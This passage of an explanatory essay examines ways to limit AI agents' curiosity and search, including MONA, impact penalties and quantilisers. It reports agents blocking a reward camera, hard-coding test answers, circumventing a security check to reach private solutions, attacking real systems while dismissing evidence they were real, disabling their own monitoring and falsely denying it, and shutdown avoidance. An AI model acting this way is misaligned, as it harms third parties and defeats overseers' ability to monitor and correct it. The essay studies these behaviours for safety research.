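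The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could push in a second block and earn twice the reward. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in one block, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but they could still find one that worked well without leading it to block the camera.

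The approval must not depend on the action's results. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

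In another experiment, on auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the collusion the researchers expected, so they couldn't test whether MONA prevented it. The two successful language-model experiments had only two steps each and used a model that is now old. They are good evidence that the incentive exists and that MONA can remove it, but not that an overseer could give useful approval throughout a month-long project.

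### Impact penalties

Short horizons and trusted distributions restrict how an agent chooses. An *impact penalty* instead restricts how much its choice may change the world. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, name unintended consequences as one of two main obstacles to alignment. A simple penalty gives an action the score

$$U(a) - \lambda\,d(w_a, w_0)$$

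where $d$ measures the difference between the world after the action, $w_a$, and the world if the agent had done nothing, $w_0$. Suppose an AI can water a field with 100 litres from a river for a harvest of 1, or with 60 litres for a harvest of 0.9. With a penalty of 0.005 per litre, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the AI takes less water.

But reducing $d$ as far as possible is another extreme. An AI that did this might water the field and then divert a neighbour's stream into the river to restore the river's level, like Yudkowsky's AI that cures a patient and then makes sure the patient dies. An upper limit on impact, with no reward for going below it, would remove most of the incentive to do this. Designers would still have to decide which differences $d$ should count, since an AI penalised only for changing the river's level has no reason to protect the river's fish.

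### Whether limited agents still seek power

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves, roughly, that if changing an agent's goal can easily redirect it, and more outcomes are available with power than without it, the agent will tend to seek power for most goals. The theorem covers many ways of choosing, including satisficing and quantilising, so limiting an agent's search may not make it safe.

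Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One happens if the agent lets people switch it off, and the other nine require it to stay on. Across all the ways of assigning ten different utilities to these outcomes, a maximiser avoids being switched off in nine-tenths of cases, because the switch-off outcome gets the highest utility in only one-tenth. A quantiliser with $q = 0.3$ and a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability picks at random from the best three. Averaged over all the cases, it also avoids being switched off nine times in ten, as does a satisficer that accepts the best three and picks among them at random.

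This is a strong objection to the claim that choosing less carefully is enough, but a much weaker one against a quantiliser with a good base distribution. If the base distribution allows the shutdown 99.9 per cent of the time, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ can avoid it at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever its goal. The theorem's "most goals" also weights every rearrangement equally, whereas training doesn't pick goals at random.

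One critic of quantilisers objects that an agent doesn't need an extreme goal to come into conflict with people. If its goal is to make a few trillion paperclips and it predicts that people will switch it off before it finishes, getting rid of people may be the surest way to succeed. The base distribution again makes this unlikely, because human workers almost never respond to an order by getting rid of humanity. But this protection is weaker for long projects than for single decisions, because an agent could reach the same result through a series of individually ordinary steps.

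### Whether the limits cost too much

Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that making agents optimise less strongly wouldn't be worth the lost performance. It expects that loss to be significant because such a limit restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. The paper discusses short planning horizons separately and cites MONA as a way to avoid multi-step tricks.

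The size of the loss depends on how often attempts drawn from the base distribution succeed. If one human attempt in 20 would solve a problem, and the utility function scores solutions above failures, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ will solve it every time. If only one attempt in a million would work, the quantiliser will succeed at most once in ten thousand tries. DeepMind's judgement is therefore convincing for work nobody has managed before, but too broad for jobs people already do reasonably well.

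MONA has a similar drawback. If the overseer's approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do from each new position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", because an overseer would have had no reason to approve a move that top Go players at first took for a mistake. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited, and suggested better monitoring instead.

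Comparing agents by the proxy alone also exaggerates how much performance is lost by limiting search. The insulin controller without a penalty did best on its proxy but left the patient much worse off than the base policy did. Limiting an agent's search sacrifices real performance only when more search would have found something better by people's own standards. That is likely in chess or factoring, where results can be checked exactly, and much less certain when the only measure is a reward model.

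## What trained language models show, and what training can remove

Restricting an agent's motives or its search can reduce its performance, so designers need to know whether their models have the drives they want to contain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 language models for five motives that could lead a model away from what people intend. One is curiosity, which they define as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards AI systems over people, and sycophancy, or seeking approval even when doing so compromises truth or safety.

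### Measuring curiosity

Each model's curiosity score is the average of two rates. The first is how often it asked a clarifying question when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second is how often it chose to explore something unknown in 150 multiple-choice questions where exploring meant giving up some safety.

A clarifying question is weak evidence of curiosity. If a customer asks for a flight to San José, a travel agent has to ask whether she means the city in California or the one in Costa Rica to sell her the right ticket. Proposals for limited AI also recommend checking with the user. A model that asked about every ambiguous request and never sacrificed safety to explore would have a curiosity score of 0.5. A model that never asked, but sacrificed safety to explore half the time, would score only 0.25, although it is more worrying.

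The multiple-choice questions are a better test because the model has to give something up to explore. But they only record which option the model picks, and a model that has learned to recognise the safe answer may behave differently when it has tools and a job to finish.

Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for the other motives. Many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and bias towards AI, while scores for self-preservation and power-seeking fell in between and varied a lot from model to model. Letting three Qwen models reason before they answered raised the average of their five scores by 18 to 33 per cent, with the largest effect on bias towards AI. The low curiosity scores are only partly reassuring, because a model can also score low by guessing what an ambiguous request means when it should ask. The scores fit an observation by Amayuelas and colleagues that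 developers have worked mostly on getting agents to answer questions, and much less on getting them to come up with good ones.

Huang and colleagues then tested the models on 400 simulated cases based on 20 scenarios, five of which involve curiosity. In one, an agent has to summarise data from a list of approved pages and finds a link to private data. It fails if it follows the link and hides this from a monitor. Across the 13 models, the failure rate correlated strongly (0.84) with an overall risk score, which multiplies a model's average score for the five motives by its scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitors. This correlation doesn't show that curiosity contributes to the failures.

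Some of the scenarios also give the agent its motive. In another of the five, the agent must analyse a malicious program and destroy it, and it fails if it secretly keeps a copy. But in the published example, the agent's instructions tell it to keep one. A model that keeps a copy is following those instructions, whether or not the program interests it.

### Agents that overlook the answer

An agent without much curiosity should still investigate whatever would help with its task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the note in 97.5 per cent of attempts and used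 the command in 0.5 per cent.

The other results were less extreme. On a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal, three models saw a file containing the solution in about 80 per cent of attempts, and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent. On SWE-bench, the set of real software problems, they saw the file in 53 to 98 per cent of attempts and used it in 6 to 17 per cent.

Another model read the agents' reasoning and found no case where an agent suspected a trap. Usually the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The agents were able to use the solution, since they solved far more tasks when the experimenters put it in the user's request or the agent's first step of reasoning.

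Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", but it isn't a curiosity drive in the sense used here. The solution would have helped with the task, so an incurious agent that estimated the value of information well would have looked at it. The experiment therefore shows that these agents often fail to investigate even for instrumental reasons. It is also evidence against describing them as maximisers of their test scores, since a competent maximiser would have used the solution. Training models not to cheat may have taught some agents to pass over ready-made answers without comment, but this probably isn't the main explanation, because gpt-oss-120b's rate of using the solutions to the terminal tasks rose from 11 to 37 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

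Adding a file-editing tool helped agents fix more software but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44 per cent of the tasks there on a single try, against 35 per cent for one trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. But the AppWorld-only model used the planted solution less often, and with ten tries at each task it solved slightly fewer, 66 per cent against 69. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training examples rarely contain surprises, so models learn to look for what they expect and ignore the rest.

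Researchers tried three ways of training agents to use planted solutions more often. They selected training examples that began with curious first steps, removed files partway through a task and put them back, and inserted misleading steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these worked. Prompting agents to investigate every file they found did help, and the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also gave the best results on ordinary terminal tasks. So a designer who discouraged investigation in general would also lose useful performance.

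### Agents that don't give up

These experiments used models that are now old. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a stronger one with nearly the opposite fault. OpenAI had built it to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out. On one job, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked the attempt, it worked around the check, whereas the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiment had ignored solutions that they were free to open.

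In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was instructed to retrieve a secret from a computer in a fictional scenario and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which models dismissed or misread evidence that the systems were real.

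The models differed in what would make them stop. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though it usually continued in reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

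ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two stranger incidents that OpenAI reported in October. One agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring tool from a program so that the program would match an example it was copying, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company was still trying to work out whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

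### Whether persistence is maximisation

One agent worked for 34 hours and broke into other people's systems to finish a test. Its goal was limited, since the job would be over once it had the secret, but it looked like an unbounded maximiser because it had no limit on effort or methods. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to abandon the task.

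A satisficer could behave in the same way. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that retrieves the secret, and no permitted plan works. It will reject each permitted plan and try stranger ones until one succeeds or it runs out of ideas. The tests had no intended solution within their scope. They also mixed signs of reality and simulation, and Anthropic had never before run a cybersecurity exercise that combined these two features. Lowering the agent's standards wouldn't help if the task is all or nothing, so the agent would need a rule for giving up and reporting failure.

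Some of the evidence counts against maximisation. Opus 4.7 was deterred by signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which an agent that cared only about the chance of getting the secret would have ignored. Mythos 5 behaved more like such an agent, but even it stopped when the evidence was clear enough. Maximisation also explains the October incidents poorly, because turning off security alerts doesn't obviously make a repair more likely to succeed. A misread instruction explains the disabled alerts better, though it doesn't explain the other agent's false denial.

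A more informative test would give a model a task it can finish, then leave it running with spare time and computing power. A maximiser would keep checking and protecting the result, like the AI that counts its paperclips forever, while a merely persistent agent would stop. The set-point tests on small, older models found runaway consumption, but the worst of it seems to come from the models continuing a number pattern.

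These incidents show little curiosity either. The internal research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it had reached was real, but the answer mattered to its task. The closest case is a minor one from OpenAI's July report, in which a model noticed that a resource was missing and began looking around other machines under its owner's account. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this, but the model may have been looking for the missing resource.

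### Fading, shaping and capping a bonus

If designers do use a curiosity bonus, they can limit its effects through the reward. The simplest way is to fade it out:

$$r_t = e_t + \lambda_k\, i_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the task reward, $i_t$ is the bonus, and $\lambda_k$ is a weight that shrinks towards zero as the training round $k$ increases. If the weight starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent each round, it is below 0.01 after 500 rounds. Fading the bonus out is a gradual version of Byrnes's suggestion to switch curiosity off once an AI knows enough. If the bonus fades too early, the agent may not yet have found the rewards that the bonus was meant to lead it to.

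A second method, *potential-based shaping*, is the general form of the bonus that Wan and colleagues gave their tutor for learning about a student. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$ that scores each situation, and when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total task reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The later terms cancel, as they do for the tutor, so the total with the bonus is

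$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Suppose the tutor expects 5 points if it first asks how a student likes to learn, and 4 if it starts the lesson immediately. With $\Phi(s) = 2$, these become 3 and 2, so asking is still better by 1 point. If the tutor had expected only 3 points from asking, the bonus wouldn't have made asking the better choice.

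Wan and colleagues compared bonuses of this kind with others that lack the guarantee. When they rewarded a tutor model at every turn for how accurately it had identified the student's learning style, it learned to prolong conversations, since each extra turn brought more reward. When they rewarded only increases in accuracy, it didn't. Another model rated the conversations from one of the increase-based rewards better than those from the per-turn reward 81 per cent of the time.

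A further version rewarded certainty about the student's learning style, whether or not the tutor was right. That tutor insisted on hands-on activities even when a student had said that stories worked better. Wan and colleagues think it was trying to get the program that classified students to label this one as a particular type. This is a mild form of the locked-box problem, in which an agent can burn the box to be certain of what is in it. Wan and colleagues' remedy is to check the tutor's guesses against the student's real preference.

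A cap is the third method. Suppose the bonus is never negative and its total can't exceed $B$. Let $E^*$ be the most task reward that any policy can earn on average, and $E$ the amount that an ideal agent earns when it maximises task reward plus bonus. The agent could always follow the best policy for the task and collect at least $E^*$. So its own total, which is at most $E + B$, can't be lower than that, and

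$$E \ge E^* - B$$

If a robot vacuum cleaner could collect 100 grams of dust and the cap is worth 5 grams, it will therefore still collect at least 95 grams on average. The cap has to apply to the total, because even a limit of 0.01 grams a second allows 864 grams over a day.

The cap protects only what the task reward measures. If the robot can look through the owner's drawers without collecting less dust, it has a reason to do so until it has earned the full bonus. Training with MONA would remove more of this incentive, because it rewards an agent for gathering information only if an overseer can see how that information is useful.

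### Why a motive can outlast its reward

These methods change an agent's reward, but that may not change its motives as designers intend. An agent may keep a motive from early training after the reward for it is gone. It may also acquire a motive that nobody rewarded, if that motive led to the right behaviour in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

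Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where it earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the far end, often passing the coin on the way. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key made sense. When they made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

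As with the keys, an agent that always benefits from information in training may come to want information it has no use for. Shah, Varma and colleagues described something close to this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They showed Gopher, a language model, examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks the user for the missing values before it answers. When they gave it a problem with nothing missing, it still asked a needless question. The model picked up this habit from examples in its prompt, without any change to its network, so this is weak evidence about lasting motives. But it does show how a model that has learned to ask for information it needs can also ask when it needs none.

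Fading out a bonus may leave such a habit in place because later training corrects only what noticeably lowers the reward. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has learned to look into every unfamiliar room, and each look reduces the dust it collects by 0.01 grams. If the amount of dust varies by about 10 grams from house to house, it would take around a million cleaning runs for the average loss to be as large as the random error. The habit could easily last until the robot is in a customer's house, where it might look into a bathroom with someone in it.

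More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. To curb curiosity, designers could include situations in which investigating is wasteful, such as a sealed room that the robot knows to be clean, but they can include only the situations they think of in advance.

Training can also spread a habit beyond the setting in which designers rewarded it. OpenAI's models developed an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which began in an optional "Nerdy" personality (TokenFeed, 2026). Training had rewarded the habit only in that personality, but it appeared elsewhere, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool never to mention goblins. This habit was harmless, but a tendency to explore might spread in the same way.

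### Training against a motive

Designers can also train directly against a motive they have found. Huang and colleagues tried this on the model Qwen3.5-27B. For each of the five motives, they had the model write about a thousand examples of good behaviour, which people then checked. They trained the model on different combinations of these examples. They counted a case as a failure only if the model did something harmful and a monitor missed it.

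| Training | Failure rate | Average on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 86.2 |
| The highest-scoring motive only | 0.28 | 85.2 |
| Three motives with scores above 0.3 | 0.25 | 85.7 |
| All five motives | 0.25 | 83.5 |

The three motives were self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy. The selective version left out curiosity and power-seeking because the model already scored low on both. It prevented as many failures as training on all five and did less damage to the model's abilities.

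This doesn't show that training against curiosity is useless. The researchers kept the total amount of training roughly equal, so the model saw each example twice when they used all five sets and three times when they used three. Weaker training on the other examples might have cancelled out any benefit from the curiosity examples. The model also wasn't very curious by their measure to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how to treat one that is. The best version still failed in about 100 of the 400 cases, down from 128. Telling the monitor which tricks the model was best at reduced the failure rate further, to 22%.

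Instructions are easier to apply than training but less dependable. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language-model agents in realistic scenarios that contained no harmful requests. Agents still took harmful actions, at rates that depended on the motive. Safety instructions and filters had unstable or limited effects. The agent's persona and whether the scenario was presented as real both made a large difference. A safety prompt that works for one persona may therefore fail for another.

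Retraining has reduced excessive persistence, too. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. They always wrote beforehand that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test.

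OpenAI found that its long-running model was bad at remembering instructions over a long job, and that training it to remember them better also kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that part of the problem was forgetting, which changing the model's motives would not fix. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is better at staying within the authorised scope of a task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to CNA, an Astra agent removed its own monitor in October.

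### Developers who want curiosity

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement published in January 2026 of how the model should act and why, lists curiosity among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude will have, along with calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. Anthropic's reasons concern character in general rather than curiosity specifically. A model trained only to conform would have no other ethics to fall back on if it stopped conforming, and training for obedience and indifference might have unwanted effects on its other behaviour. Anthropic also notes that people have a lot of experience with humanlike minds and very little with alien ones, so it would rather not move further from the familiar kind than necessary.

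These reasons support giving a model some values of its own, but they don't show that curiosity has to be one of them. The curiosity Anthropic describes also needn't be a drive that competes with the task. A librarian can be interested in a reader's question without going through the reader's bag. Anthropic gives safety priority over Claude's other values and asks Claude to stay within what people have authorised. It also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation isn't real when a task runs into an obstacle. Mythos 5 repeatedly drew that conclusion on poor evidence, so the written instruction wasn't enough to prevent it.

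OpenAI has put more emphasis on limiting which goals its models pursue. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told them to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself. That rules out seeking knowledge as an end in itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this version, models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

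By this standard, the agent that turned off the security alerts misjudged its scope, because nobody who asks for quiet during a search wants those alerts off. But a scope that depends on intent requires good judgement, and an agent might wrongly infer that its user would want it to investigate further. A fixed list of permitted folders is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

Both companies are counting on values learned in training to carry over to situations the training didn't cover. The evidence for this is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those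 in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

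Neither account is specifically about curiosity, but both matter to a designer who wants to limit it. A thousand examples of an agent leaving sealed rooms alone might teach it only about sealed rooms, and it could still open a private folder on an office computer. Training it on the reasons for respecting people's privacy might work better in the office. The designer would still have to test it there, preferably without the agent knowing it was a test.
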